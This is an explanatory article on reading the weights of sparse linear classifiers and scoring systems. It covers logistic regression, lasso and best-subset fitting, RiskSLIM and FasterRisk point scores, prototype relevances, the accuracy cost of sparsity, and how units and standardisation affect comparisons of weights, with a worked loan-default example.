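# Reading the attribute weights of a sparse classifier

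## What a sparse classifier computes and what its weights are

A classifier is a rule for sorting cases into classes, such as loan applicants into likely defaulters and likely repayers, or patients into ill and healthy. A computer fits the rule to past cases whose class is known, and people then apply it to new ones. A sparse linear classifier is one of the simplest such rules. It takes a few facts about a case, multiplies each by a fixed number, adds up the products and compares the total with a cut-off. Those few numbers are the whole rule, so it fits on a card and anyone can work out a decision by hand. People have used such rules in credit scoring, medicine and criminal justice for decades.

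Only some interpretations of a sparse classifier's weights are safe, and telling which ones requires precise terms. For example, a large positive weight on "missed payments" looks like evidence that the classifier relies on missed payments, and perhaps that missed payments cause default.

### The formula

The facts about a case are its attributes, which much of the literature calls features. Each attribute is a number, and a yes-or-no fact enters as 1 or 0. Every attribute x_j has a weight w_j, a signed number that stays the same from case to case. The intercept b is a constant that every case receives. Together they give the score:

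score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_p x_p = b + Σ w_j x_j

In logistic regression, the most common model of this form for two classes, the score has a definite meaning. One class, usually the event of interest, counts as the positive class. If p is its probability, then p/(1 − p) is its odds, and the score is the natural logarithm of those odds, or log-odds:

score = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logistic function turns the score back into a probability:

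p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of zero therefore means an even chance. A score of +0.7 means odds of about two to one in favour of the positive class, and +1.4 means about four to one. Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026) explain these odds in *SeqMaestro*, their paper on a system for fitting readable models to DNA and RNA sequences. Negative scores favour the other class in the same proportions.

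### A classifier for loan defaults

Suppose a lender wants to predict default and has four attributes for each applicant: the percentage of the credit limit in use, the number of missed payments, the years in the current job, and income. Default is the positive class, and the intercept is −3.59.

| Attribute | Mean | Standard deviation | Weight | Weight × mean | Standardised weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
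| Credit limit in use (%) | 40 | 20 | 0.04 | 1.60 | 0.8 |
| Missed payments | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Years in present job | 6 | 5 | −0.06 | −0.36 | −0.3 |
| Income | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An applicant who is average in every respect scores −3.59 + 1.60 + 0.35 − 0.36 = −2.00. The logistic function converts this to 1/(1 + e²), a default risk of about 12%. The lender declines applications at a predicted risk of 20% or more, which corresponds to a score of at least ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.386, so the average applicant gets the loan. Someone who uses 70% of the limit and is otherwise average scores 0.04 × 30 = 1.2 higher, at −0.8. Their predicted risk is 31%, so the lender declines the application. The cut-off is a policy choice and not part of the formula, so a lender could accept this applicant by raising it to 35% without changing any weights.

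The intercept is the score of an applicant whose attributes are all zero, someone who has used no credit, missed no payments and just started a job. Such an applicant could exist, and the classifier would give them a risk of 2.7%. In a medical classifier, the all-zero case might include a blood pressure of zero, and the intercept would then not be the score of any real patient.

The raw weights are in different units. The 0.04 is per percentage point of credit in use, while the 0.7 is per missed payment, so nobody can compare them as they stand. Standardisation puts attributes on a common scale by replacing each value x_j with z_j = (x_j − m_j)/s_j, its distance from the mean m_j in standard deviations s_j. Substituting this into the formula gives

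score = (b + Σ w_j m_j) + Σ (w_j s_j) z_j

which for the lender is −2 + 0.8 z₁ + 0.7 z₂ − 0.3 z₃. The products w_j s_j are the standardised weights, each the change in score for a change of one standard deviation in its attribute. The intercept has become the score of the average applicant. Every applicant still gets exactly the same score as before, because only the units have changed. Saveliev and colleagues standardise before they fit, so their weights come out in these units from the start. Other software reports raw weights, and a reader has to know which kind is on the page.

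Income has a weight of zero, so changing it cannot change the score. The attributes with nonzero weights form the support of the classifier, which here has three members. A classifier is sparse when its support is small compared with the number of available attributes. Three out of four is hardly sparse, but real problems start with more attributes. For example, to predict where an enzyme pauses as it copies a gene, Saveliev and colleagues gave some of their models 404 yes-or-no attributes, one for each possible base at each of 101 positions, and then reduced every model to ten. The fitting procedure produces the zeros by penalising the use of attributes.

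Lu (2026), in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, calls a solution sparse when most of its entries are "zero or negligible". An attribute whose weight is exactly zero can be removed from the card without changing the classifier's score, but many small weights can add up to a sizeable part of that score. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) warn in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that rounding all the small weights to zero can lose much of the classifier's predictive power.

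Some sparse classifiers also restrict their weights to small whole numbers. These are called scoring systems, or risk scores when a table converts the total into a probability. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes one that predicts arrest within three years of release from prison. Three conditions on prior arrests and one for release between the ages of 18 and 24 add a point each, and release at 40 or older subtracts one. A total of −1 means a risk of 11.9%, 0 means 26.9%, 1 means 50.0%, and so on up to 95.3% for a total of 4. These probabilities again come from the logistic function, with an intercept of −1. An algorithm chose both the conditions and the points, though the result looks like a rule of thumb that someone wrote from experience.

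### The case for classifiers that people can read

Rudin, a computer scientist, wrote that paper to criticize a common practice in high-stakes fields such as bail, parole and medicine. Developers fit a "black box", a model too complicated for anyone to follow, and then fit a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin argues that the second model must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the first, nobody would need the first. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a user cannot tell which cases those are.

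The two models may also agree on their outputs while using different attributes. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the outputs of COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Because the linear model depended on race, ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. But the weights described only ProPublica's model, and Rudin objects that COMPAS may not use race beyond the information already contained in age and criminal history.

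The weights of a sparse classifier avoid this problem when the classifier itself makes the decisions. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) propose judging an explanation by whether the model's predictions can be rebuilt from it, and *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* measures how far several popular methods fall short. A linear classifier's predictions can be rebuilt exactly from its weights and intercept, because these are the model.

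Rudin also describes practical advantages of short formulas. COMPAS can need more than 130 inputs, which people enter by hand. If they mistype 1% of entries and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms will contain an error, compared with about 5% for forms with five inputs. Readers can also see what a short formula leaves out. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current offence, and a judge who could see the formula would know to weigh that separately.

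Researchers disagree about whether readable models are less accurate. Rudin argues that they usually are not when the data are tables of meaningful attributes, and points to a 2018 credit-scoring competition run by FICO, where readable models did as well as black boxes. Rudin and colleagues concede that making a model extremely small almost always reduces its accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), which reviews the dispute, describes a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were slightly more accurate. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that explicitly optimise for sparsity take significantly longer to train. The evidence supports trying a sparse classifier first and measuring how much accuracy it loses on the task at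 hand, rather than assuming it loses none.

Readability is a loose notion. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) found that authors used "interpretable" for several different properties, often without saying which. One is simulatability, which means that a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Another is decomposability, which means that each input and each weight has a plain meaning of its own. A third concerns the fitting procedure, which for linear models can be proved to converge to a unique solution. Lipton distinguishes these properties from explanations given after the fact that don't show how the model works.

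The loan classifier has the first two properties, but a linear classifier can easily lack them. Nobody can work through a sum over ten thousand attributes, and if the attributes are themselves the output of elaborate processing, a person learns very little from the weight on one of them. Lipton concludes that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep neural networks, and that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say in which sense. Sparsity mainly helps with the first property. Rudin and colleagues value sparsity for that reason, but they caution that a sparser model is not always more interpretable, and that being able to read a model may give people grounds to distrust it.

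### Three meanings of "relies on"

The phrase "the classifier relies on this attribute" is also ambiguous. Applied to missed payments, it can mean that the formula uses the number of missed payments, that missed payments and default are associated among applicants, or that changing an applicant's missed payments would change whether that applicant defaults.

The weights show which attributes the formula uses. If an attribute's weight is not zero, changing that attribute while holding the others fixed changes the score by an amount that anyone can calculate. This holds whatever the data looked like and whatever causes default. Rudin and colleagues mean use in this sense when they write that sparse linear models do not need SHAP, a popular method for dividing a prediction among the attributes, because the formula already shows which attributes it uses and how.

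Among the applicants, an attribute is associated with default if knowing only its value changes the probability of default. A weight measures how the log-odds change with the attribute when the other attributes in the formula stay fixed. *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026), which uses logistic regression to predict which configurations pass, therefore treats the signs of the weights as "conditional associations". An attribute's weight and its association with the class can even have opposite signs. In one of Lipton's examples, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

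The lender cannot conclude from income's zero weight that income is unrelated to default. Poorer applicants may default more often, but credit use and missed payments may already carry most of that information. A nonzero weight does not establish a relationship either. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) show in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that the best possible linear classifier can put weight on an attribute that has no association with the class. They argue that the usual reading of linear weights implicitly assumes that the attributes are statistically independent of one another, which attributes on a loan application rarely are. They therefore reject the idea that simple models explain themselves. Much of their apparent conflict with Rudin and colleagues comes from a difference in meaning, since Rudin and colleagues describe what the formula computes, while Haufe and colleagues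 ask what one may infer from it about the data and the world.

An effect on the outcome is even harder to establish. According to Lipton, FICO, whose credit scores US lenders widely use, has built its models with logistic regression and gave interpretability as a reason. Lipton also describes how borrowers can improve such a score by asking for a higher credit limit and spending as before. Suppose an applicant to the invented lender owes $1,200 on a limit of $2,000 and is otherwise average. Credit use is 60%, the score is −1.2, the predicted risk is 23%, and the lender declines. If the card company doubles the limit, credit use falls to 30%, the score to −2.4 and the predicted risk to 8%. The lender then accepts, although the applicant still owes $1,200 and is no better able to repay it.

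The weight of 0.04 correctly described the formula all along, but to learn whether lower credit use would reduce defaults, the lender would need an experiment or a well-supported account of what causes people to default. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about advice to rejected applicants, such as "increase salary." They note that people tend to assume a change that improves the prediction will also improve the real chance of repayment, but the model doesn't guarantee this.

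## Fitting a classifier that uses few attributes

A computer fits a linear classifier by searching for the intercept and weights that make a measure of error, the loss, as small as possible on past cases. Logistic regression uses the logistic loss. If y is +1 for a case in the positive class and −1 for any other case, the loss on that case is

ln(1 + e^(−y × score))

The lender's average applicant scores −2. The loss is 0.13 if that applicant repays and 2.13 if they default, so a confident mistake adds far more to the total loss than a correct prediction.

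Minimising the average loss alone almost never produces a weight of exactly zero. In any finite set of cases, even an attribute that is pure noise correlates slightly with the classes by chance, so it gets a small weight. To obtain a sparse classifier, the analyst has to add a penalty that grows with the size of the weights or limit the number of nonzero weights.

### The L1 penalty

The most common charge is the L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The fit then minimises

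average loss + λ Σ |w_j|

The analyst chooses λ, and larger values generally leave fewer attributes in the classifier. The intercept has no penalty because it only sets the overall level of risk. Robert Tibshirani named the method the lasso in 1996, though geophysicists had used the idea a decade earlier.

The L1 penalty also works for a support vector machine, a linear classifier that replaces the logistic loss with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y × score). The hinge loss is zero for every case that lies on the correct side of the boundary by a margin of at least 1. The standard support vector machine penalises squared weights and keeps every attribute, while the L1 version drops some. The score is not a log-odds in either version.

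A simplified problem shows where the exact zeros come from. Suppose the attributes are standardised and uncorrelated with one another, and the loss is the squared error of ordinary linear regression. The objective then splits into a separate problem for each weight, which is to minimise

½(w − a)² + λ|w|

Here a is the attribute's association with the outcome, which is also the weight it would get without a penalty. Take a positive a. For positive w, the slope of this expression is w − a + λ. If a is larger than λ, the slope reaches zero at w = a − λ, and that is the best weight. If a is smaller than λ, the slope is positive for every positive w, so any step away from zero makes the objective worse and the best weight is exactly zero. Negative associations work the same way in mirror image. The resulting rule is soft thresholding:

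w = sign(a) × max(|a| − λ, 0)

With λ = 0.1, associations of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.08 give weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.

Ridge regression uses a squared penalty, ½λw², and sets no weights to exactly zero. The penalty's slope, λw, approaches zero as w does, so the penalty doesn't hold the weight of a weakly associated attribute at zero. The same three associations give weights of 0.45, 0.27 and 0.07.

Logistic regression has no formula this simple, but it has the same threshold. The prediction error on each case is the actual class (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability. An attribute can have a weight of zero only if the product of its value and this error, averaged over the cases, is no larger than λ in size. An attribute therefore gets a nonzero weight only if it helps enough with the errors that the other attributes leave, and income may not have helped enough at the lender.

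### Units, penalty strength and refitting

The L1 penalty depends on the units of the attributes. The lender's weight on credit use is 0.04 per percentage point. If the lender recorded credit use as a fraction between 0 and 1, the same classifier would need a weight of 4, and the penalty on it would be a hundred times as large. This change of units could remove credit use from the classifier. Analysts therefore standardise the attributes before applying the penalty, which makes the weight 0.8 in either unit. They calculate the means and standard deviations from the cases used for fitting and use the same values to standardise new cases.

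Standardising yes-or-no attributes reduces the penalty on rare ones relative to common ones. An attribute that is true of half the cases has a standard deviation of 0.5, and one that is true of 1% has a standard deviation of about 0.1. After standardisation, the penalty for a raw weight of 1 is 0.5λ on the common attribute and only 0.1λ on the rare one. Without standardisation, the penalty is λ on both, and the rare attribute is much less likely to be selected. Neither choice is wrong, but they can produce different lists of attributes.

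To choose λ, analysts usually fit the classifier at many values, from one so large that every weight is zero down to nearly zero. The sequence of fits is called the regularisation path. In the example with three associations, the first attribute gets a nonzero weight when λ falls below 0.5, the second below 0.3 and the third below 0.08. Analysts then compare the fits by cross-validation. They split the cases into, say, five parts, fit on four, measure performance on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been held out once.

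Ustun and Rudin (2019), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, used this procedure to obtain baselines for their own method. They fitted 1,100 penalised logistic regressions on each dataset and, among those within a size limit, chose the one with the highest cross-validated AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC selected for being the highest overestimates future performance. When they selected using cross-validated scores of the finished classifiers, they therefore repeated the whole selection inside each fold and tested the chosen classifier on cases that the selection had not used.

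The weights on the path are also too small. Soft thresholding subtracted 0.1 from each weight, turning 0.5 into 0.4 and 0.3 into 0.2, so the weaker attribute lost proportionally more. The first weight was about 1.7 times the second before the penalty and is twice the second after it. In logistic regression, shrinkage also pulls the predicted risks towards the average. A common remedy is to use the penalty only to choose the attributes, then refit the classifier on those attributes without the penalty. In the example, this restores the weights to 0.5 and 0.3.

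If the chosen attributes separate the two classes perfectly, refitting has no finite solution unless a small squared penalty or a cap on the weights remains, because the logistic loss keeps falling as the weights grow. Refitting also uses the same cases used to select the attributes, so the weights tend to be somewhat exaggerated. Readers of published weights therefore need to know whether the weights are shrunken or refitted, as well as whether they are raw or standardised.

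### The elastic net

The elastic net, which Hui Zou and Trevor Hastie introduced in 2005, combines the absolute and the squared penalty:

average loss + λ [α Σ |w_j| + (1 − α) Σ w_j²]

Setting α to 1 gives the lasso, and setting it to 0 gives ridge regression. The absolute part still produces exact zeros. The squared part guarantees a single best solution, which the lasso lacks when two attributes are identical. The lasso also tends to keep one of a group of correlated attributes and drop the rest, and the squared part changes this. When there are more attributes than cases, as in genetics, the lasso can select at most as many attributes as there are cases, and the squared part removes that limit.

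The elastic net has these benefits, but it shrinks the weights twice. On uncorrelated attributes, it first subtracts a constant from the size of each weight, as the lasso does, and then divides the result by a number greater than 1. It also tends to keep more attributes than the lasso, which is more useful to a biologist who wants to find every gene linked to a disease than to a lender who wants a short scorecard.

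### A fixed limit on the number of attributes

The lasso and the elastic net tie the number of attributes to the amount of shrinkage. An analyst who wants only five attributes has to raise λ until five remain, and by then the penalty has shrunk those five severely. The alternative is to limit the count directly. Liu and Lodi (2026), in *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, minimise

loss + λ₂ Σ w_j², with at most k nonzero weights and every |w_j| ≤ M

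The squared term mainly keeps the calculation stable, and M caps the size of any weight. In the uncorrelated example, a limit of two attributes, used alone, keeps the two strongest at full size. The four approaches compare as follows, with both penalty strengths at 0.1.

| Association | Squared penalty | L1 penalty | Elastic net | Limit of two attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.5 |
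| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| 0.08 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When attributes are correlated, the best pair may not be the two that look strongest on their own, so a solver has to compare combinations. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 attributes from 1,000. Finding the best combination is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly.

Branch and bound finds the best combination of attributes without trying them all. The solver picks an attribute and splits the problem into a branch that must leave it out and a branch that may use it, then splits each branch again on another attribute. At every branch, it calculates a lower bound on the loss by solving an easier problem in which attributes may be partly included. For example, if the best classifier found so far has a loss of 0.40 and a branch has a bound of 0.42, no classifier in that branch can be better, so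 the solver discards the whole branch, which may contain millions of combinations. When no branches remain, the best classifier found so far is provably optimal. If time runs out first, the difference between its loss and the lowest remaining bound, called the optimality gap, is the most by which another classifier could improve on it.

Liu and Lodi send thousands of branches at once to a graphics processor (GPU), whereas earlier solvers examined one at a time. The GPU calculates the bounds and refits the weights on each promising set of attributes, while an ordinary processor keeps track of the tree. Liu and Lodi tested their solver on artificial logistic regression problems with k = 10, as many cases as attributes, and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring attributes, and they gave every solver three hours.

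| Attributes (and cases) | Branches examined by the new solver | New solver (seconds) | Earlier GPU solver (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3,763,479 | 4,348 | unfinished |
| 1,000 | 742,719 | 474 | unfinished |
| 2,000 | 122,299 | 161 | unfinished |
| 4,000 | 26,861 | 80 | 10,361 |
| 8,000 | 12,939 | 94 | unfinished |
| 16,000 | 3,865 | 101 | 7,790 |

The smallest problem took longest because it had the fewest cases. With little data, many combinations fit almost equally well, so the solver can discard few branches early. Two commercial solvers, Gurobi and MOSEK, finished none of the six problems, but they ran on eight CPU cores while the new solver ran on a data-centre GPU, so the earlier GPU solver is the fairer comparison.

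The new solver's advantage was smaller on real data. On a drug-discovery dataset with 2,300 cases and 89,989 attributes, it took 34 seconds to prove the best choice of 5 attributes and 37 minutes for 45. The earlier GPU solver was faster for 5 attributes, at 19 seconds. For 25 or more attributes, Gurobi ran out of time, but its optimality gap was under 0.2%, so its classifier was very nearly the best possible and the new solver mostly added the proof of optimality.

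The proof covers only the loss on the cases used for fitting, not on new cases. It is still useful when a sparse classifier performs badly. Ustun and Rudin point out that without the proof, a practitioner cannot tell whether the search missed a better classifier or the limits were too strict for any classifier to do well.

### Scoring systems with whole-number points

A scoring system needs small whole-number weights as well as few attributes. The traditional method is to fit a sparse logistic regression and round its weights. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, give an example in which the lasso penalty shrinks the weights to 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Rounding then turns them into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which drops half the attributes and gives the first two the same weight.

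Ustun and Rudin compared common rounding recipes with a direct search on six datasets, allowing at most five attributes and points from −5 to 5. One task was to predict from US census data whether a person earned over $50,000. Plain rounding reached an AUC of 0.787, and the direct search reached 0.854. Giving every selected attribute a weight of +1 or −1, a common practice in medicine and criminal justice, reached 0.814, but its predicted risks differed from the observed rates by 25 percentage points on average, compared with 2.6 points for the direct search.

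On a bank's telemarketing data, plain rounding removed every attribute, so the classifier gave all customers the same 11.9% chance of opening an account. Because the true rate was 11.3%, this classifier had the smallest calibration error of any method on the fitting data. Its AUC of 0.5 showed that it ranked customers no better than chance.

The direct search is RiskSLIM, which minimises

average logistic loss + C₀ × (number of nonzero weights)

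over whole-number weights in a permitted range. C₀ is the most that the fit may worsen to save one attribute. The analyst can add other rules, for example that the classifier may include "male" or "female" but not both. Its predecessor SLIM has the same form but counts misclassified cases instead of using the logistic loss. A SLIM score therefore suits a single yes-or-no decision and does not supply probabilities. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) describes a third objective. Net benefit credits each true positive and charges for each false positive at a rate that depends on the cut-off. At the lender's 20% cut-off, four wrongly declined applicants would cancel out one correctly declined defaulter.

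RiskSLIM is slow. Within 20 minutes it proved its answer optimal on two of the six datasets, and on a spam-filtering task its optimality gap was still 28%. FasterRisk is faster but doesn't prove its answer optimal. It adds attributes one at a time, keeping the ten best partial classifiers at each step, then collects alternatives that fit nearly as well and rounds each one's weights to whole numbers. Before rounding, it multiplies all the weights by a factor m, trying about 20 values of m. The lasso weights above, multiplied by 2, round to 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0, which preserves more of the original pattern. The user never sees m because the risk table divides it out.

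In the tests by Liu and colleagues, FasterRisk had a higher AUC than RiskSLIM even when RiskSLIM ran for an hour. FasterRisk has no proof of optimality, but it can beat RiskSLIM, an exact method, because the multiplier gives it many more classifiers to choose from. RiskSLIM also often ran out of time. On the FICO credit data, it could not finish within 15 minutes for any score with more than one attribute.

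One of the published FasterRisk scores estimates the chance that a breast lesion is malignant in patients referred for biopsy.

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Oval shape | −2 |
| Irregular shape | 4 |
| Circumscribed (sharply defined) margin | −5 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | 2 |
| Age 60 or over | 3 |

| Total | Risk | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | 6.0% | 0 | 35.2% |
| −5 | 10.6% | 1 | 42.4% |
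| −4 | 13.8% | 2 | 50.0% |
| −3 | 17.9% | 3 | 57.6% |
| −2 | 22.8% | 4 | 64.8% |
| −1 | 28.6% | 5 or more | 71.4% |

A 65-year-old with an oval, sharply defined lesion has −2 − 5 + 3 = −4 points and a risk of 13.8%. The risks in the table match an intercept of −2 and a multiplier of about 3.3, so each point multiplies the odds of malignancy by about 1.36. The table loses some information at the highest scores. An older patient with an irregular, spiculated lesion has 9 points, for which the formula gives a risk of 89%, but the table's last row gives 71.4%. The score's AUC was 0.853 on held-out cases, almost the same as on the cases used to fit it.

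Doctors also use scores of this kind. The 2HELPS2B score, an application of RiskSLIM, predicts seizures in hospital patients from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. It gives two points for one EEG pattern and one point each for four other EEG findings and a history of seizures. The risk is below 5% at a total of 0, about 12% at 1 and over 25% from 2 upwards, and the recommended monitoring times for these three groups are 1, 12 and 24 hours. Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, applied the score, which its developers had designed for continuous monitoring, to short routine recordings in a Taiwanese hospital. The seizure rate was again 12% at a score of 1, and 100% at scores of 4 or more, though only five recordings scored that high.

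Adding up the points takes seconds, but someone has to recognise the EEG patterns first, and in that study neurologists read every recording. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) argues more generally that whole-number points alone do not make a score practical to deploy.

### Prototype classifiers with relevance weights

Some sparse classifiers have no signed weights at all. Learning vector quantization represents each class by one or more prototypes, which are typical cases that the algorithm positions during training, and assigns a new case to the class of the nearest prototype. The generalized matrix version, GMLVQ, also learns how to measure distance. In its usual form, the squared distance between a case x and a prototype p is

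d(x, p) = (x − p)ᵀ Λ (x − p), with Λ = ΩᵀΩ

The matrix Ω stretches some directions in the data and compresses others. For each training case, let d⁺ be the distance to the nearest prototype of the correct class and d⁻ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. Training minimises the sum over all cases of an increasing function of

(d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻)

which is negative when the classification is correct.

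The diagonal entry Λ_jj is the relevance of attribute j. It is a sum of squares, Λ_jj = Σ_i Ω_ij², so it cannot be negative. A high relevance for missed payments would mean that differences in missed payments count heavily in the distance, but the reader would have to compare the prototypes to learn whether more missed payments point towards default or repayment. With one prototype per class, the rule is linear with weights 2Λ(p₊ − p₋), where p₊ and p₋ are the prototypes of the positive and the other class, and the signs of these weights give the direction. With several prototypes per class, the direction can change from one region of the data to another.

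GMLVQ does not produce exact zeros by itself. In 2020 Brinkrolf and Hammer, in *Sparse Metric Learning in Prototype-based Classification*, penalised all the matrix entries of an attribute as a group, so that the attribute would leave as a whole. This pushed entries close to zero without always reaching it, and they needed a second step to select the columns worth keeping. In 2026 Kaden, Voigt and colleagues, in *Enforcing Feature Sparseness while Preserving Reliable Classification for Prototype-Based Models*, gave each attribute its own multiplier s_j and minimised

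(1 − γ) × (GMLVQ cost) + γ × (number of nonzero s_j)

A count has no useful slope because it jumps from 0 to 1, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation. They first trained the ordinary classifier, then slowly raised γ and tracked performance as attributes dropped out.

### What sparsity costs in accuracy

That procedure also measures how much performance the classifier loses as it uses fewer attributes. Kaden and colleagues recorded the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing, at three points: where the loss first became statistically significant, and where it was significantly greater than 5% and 10%. The average number of remaining attributes is in brackets.

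| Dataset | All attributes | First significant loss | Loss above 5% | Loss above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 0.962 (30) | 0.936 (15.0) | 0.879 (5.2) | 0.815 (3.5) |
| Wine varieties | 0.976 (13) | 0.965 (8.3) | 0.913 (4.7) | 0.860 (3.2) |
| Diabetes | 0.533 (8) | 0.478 (4.4) | 0.439 (3.0) | 0.399 (2.6) |
| Cancer patients | 0.680 (60) | 0.633 (51.8) | 0.606 (28.7) | 0.564 (11.8) |

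Removing half the attributes from the breast tumour classifier, or more than a third from the wine classifier, reduced performance only a little. On the cancer data, which earlier work had already cut down to 60 attributes, performance fell significantly after about eight were removed. These figures may overstate how much sparsity reduces performance, because Kaden and colleagues kept Ω fixed while they removed attributes. Fully refitting the classifier on the remaining attributes could have recovered some of the loss.

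In one experiment, Brinkrolf and Hammer used logistic regression with a lasso penalty to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting, from 561 smartphone measurements. Accuracy was 97.0% with half the attributes removed, 90.6% with nine-tenths removed and 59.4% with 98% removed. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, still reached 93.8% with 98% removed, so a small set of measurements contained most of the information, and the lasso classifier failed to use it. A linear formula is a poor fit for this task, and the heavy penalty needed to remove so many attributes may also have shrunk the remaining weights too far.

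Removing attributes can also help. On artificial data in which most attributes were irrelevant, the random forest improved from 92.1% to 96.3% as the share removed rose from half to nine-tenths.

Newer methods may sacrifice less performance when limited to a few rules. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) builds points tables by boosting, which adds simple rules one after another to correct the remaining errors. On the paper's classification tasks, this approach needed 60% fewer rules on average than AutoScore, an established method, with competitive performance. However, AutoScore is a weak baseline. Liu and colleagues left it out of their main charts because its poor results on some datasets distorted the scale.

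The performance lost by using fewer attributes varies so much between tasks that an analyst has to plot performance against the number of attributes for the data at hand, over several runs. In the cancer data, the loss passed 5% at an average of 28.7 attributes, but the standard deviation across runs was 24.1.

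## Reading the sign and size of a weight

With the other attributes held fixed, each missed payment adds 0.7 to an applicant's score, each percentage point of credit in use adds 0.04, and each year in the current job subtracts 0.06. These amounts are the same for every applicant.

A positive weight moves the score towards the positive class, so the sign depends on which class the analyst called positive. If the lender had chosen repayment instead of default as the positive class, every weight and the intercept would have the opposite sign, but the decisions would stay the same. Saveliev and colleagues fitted a classifier to distinguish DNA regions accessible in the embryonic brain from those accessible in embryonic limbs. Brain was the positive class, so the positive weight on the sequence ACAAAG counts towards brain and the negative weight on CCAA counts towards limb.

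A weight can differ from the slope in a plot of one attribute against the outcome, because the weight describes a change in that attribute while the others stay fixed. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a guide from the software library scikit-learn, explains this difference. Suppose applicants with one more missed payment also use 12 percentage points more of their credit limit on average, and have been in their jobs equally long. Their scores are then higher by 0.7 + 0.04 × 12 = 1.18 on average, although the weight on missed payments is 0.7.

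### Choosing a scale for comparison

Missed payments have a larger raw weight (0.7) than credit use (0.04), but raw weights depend on the units. *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations* (Gelman, 2007) gives the extreme example of a regression of the logarithm of men's earnings on their height, where the weight is 0.024 if height is in inches and about 1,500 if it is in miles.

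Credit use ranks first instead when the weights are standardised, but one standard deviation is only one possible step size. The table shows how the score changes for other step sizes.

| Change in the attribute | Credit use | Missed payments | Years in present job |
|---|---|---|---|
| One raw unit | 0.04 | 0.7 | −0.06 |
| One standard deviation | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Two standard deviations | 1.6 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
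| 5th to 95th percentile | 2.6 | 2.1 | −0.96 |
| Lowest to highest value | 4.0 | 5.6 | −2.4 |

The percentile row uses assumed ranges of 10% to 75% for credit use, 0 to 3 for missed payments and 0 to 16 for years in the job. The last row uses assumed extremes of 0% and 100%, 0 and 8 payments, and 0 and 40 years. Missed payments rank first in the last row only because a few applicants have missed eight. Percentiles are less sensitive to such cases, but they can also mislead. If more than three-quarters of applicants have missed no payments, the 25th and 75th percentiles are both zero, so comparing them would make it look as if missed payments make no difference.

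Gelman recommends dividing numeric attributes by two standard deviations so that their weights can be compared with those of yes-or-no attributes. If half the cases have a yes-or-no attribute, its standard deviation is 0.5, so going from no to yes is a change of two standard deviations. If analysts divide numeric attributes by only one standard deviation and leave yes-or-no attributes as 0 and 1, the numeric weights correspond to a smaller change. In Gelman's logistic regression predicting whether a New York apartment has rodents, the raw weights are 0.49 for each physical defect in the apartment and 0.51 for Hispanic residents, so the two look about equally important. For a change of two standard deviations, the weight on defects is 1.47, nearly three times the weight for Hispanic residents.

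The match is poorer for rare attributes. If 10% of cases have an attribute, two standard deviations equal only 0.6, so the full step from no to yes may overstate how much the attribute matters across the population.

Gelman also accepts several objections to standardising in general. One is that the result depends on who is in the data. If the lender opened a branch where credit use varied half as much, the standardised weight there would be 0.4 and missed payments would rank first, even though the formula was the same. Another is that the standard deviation is calculated across all applicants, while the weight describes a change in one attribute with the others fixed. Applicants who have missed the same number of payments probably differ less in credit use than applicants in general, so a 20-point difference is less typical among them.

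For these reasons, Gelman suggests printing the rescaled weights next to the raw ones. An applicant who wants to know the effect of one more missed payment needs the raw weight. Calling credit use the lender's "most important" attribute is meaningful only with a stated scale, and even then the claim is fragile because 0.8 and 0.7 are so close.

### Yes-or-no attributes and categories

When a yes-or-no attribute is coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, its weight is the difference in score between yes and no. Some software uses +1 and −1 instead, which halves the weight. Gelman and Su's *standardize {arm}*, the documentation for a program that rescales attributes, lists several other codings. Coding yes and no as 0.5 and −0.5, or shifting the attribute so that its mean is zero, gives the same weight as 0/1 coding and changes only the intercept.

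A classifier usually represents an attribute with several categories as yes-or-no attributes, one for every category except a baseline. Each weight is the difference in score between its category and the baseline. In the breast-lesion score, an oval shape has −2 points, an irregular shape has 4 and any other shape has 0, so an irregular lesion scores 6 points more than an oval one.

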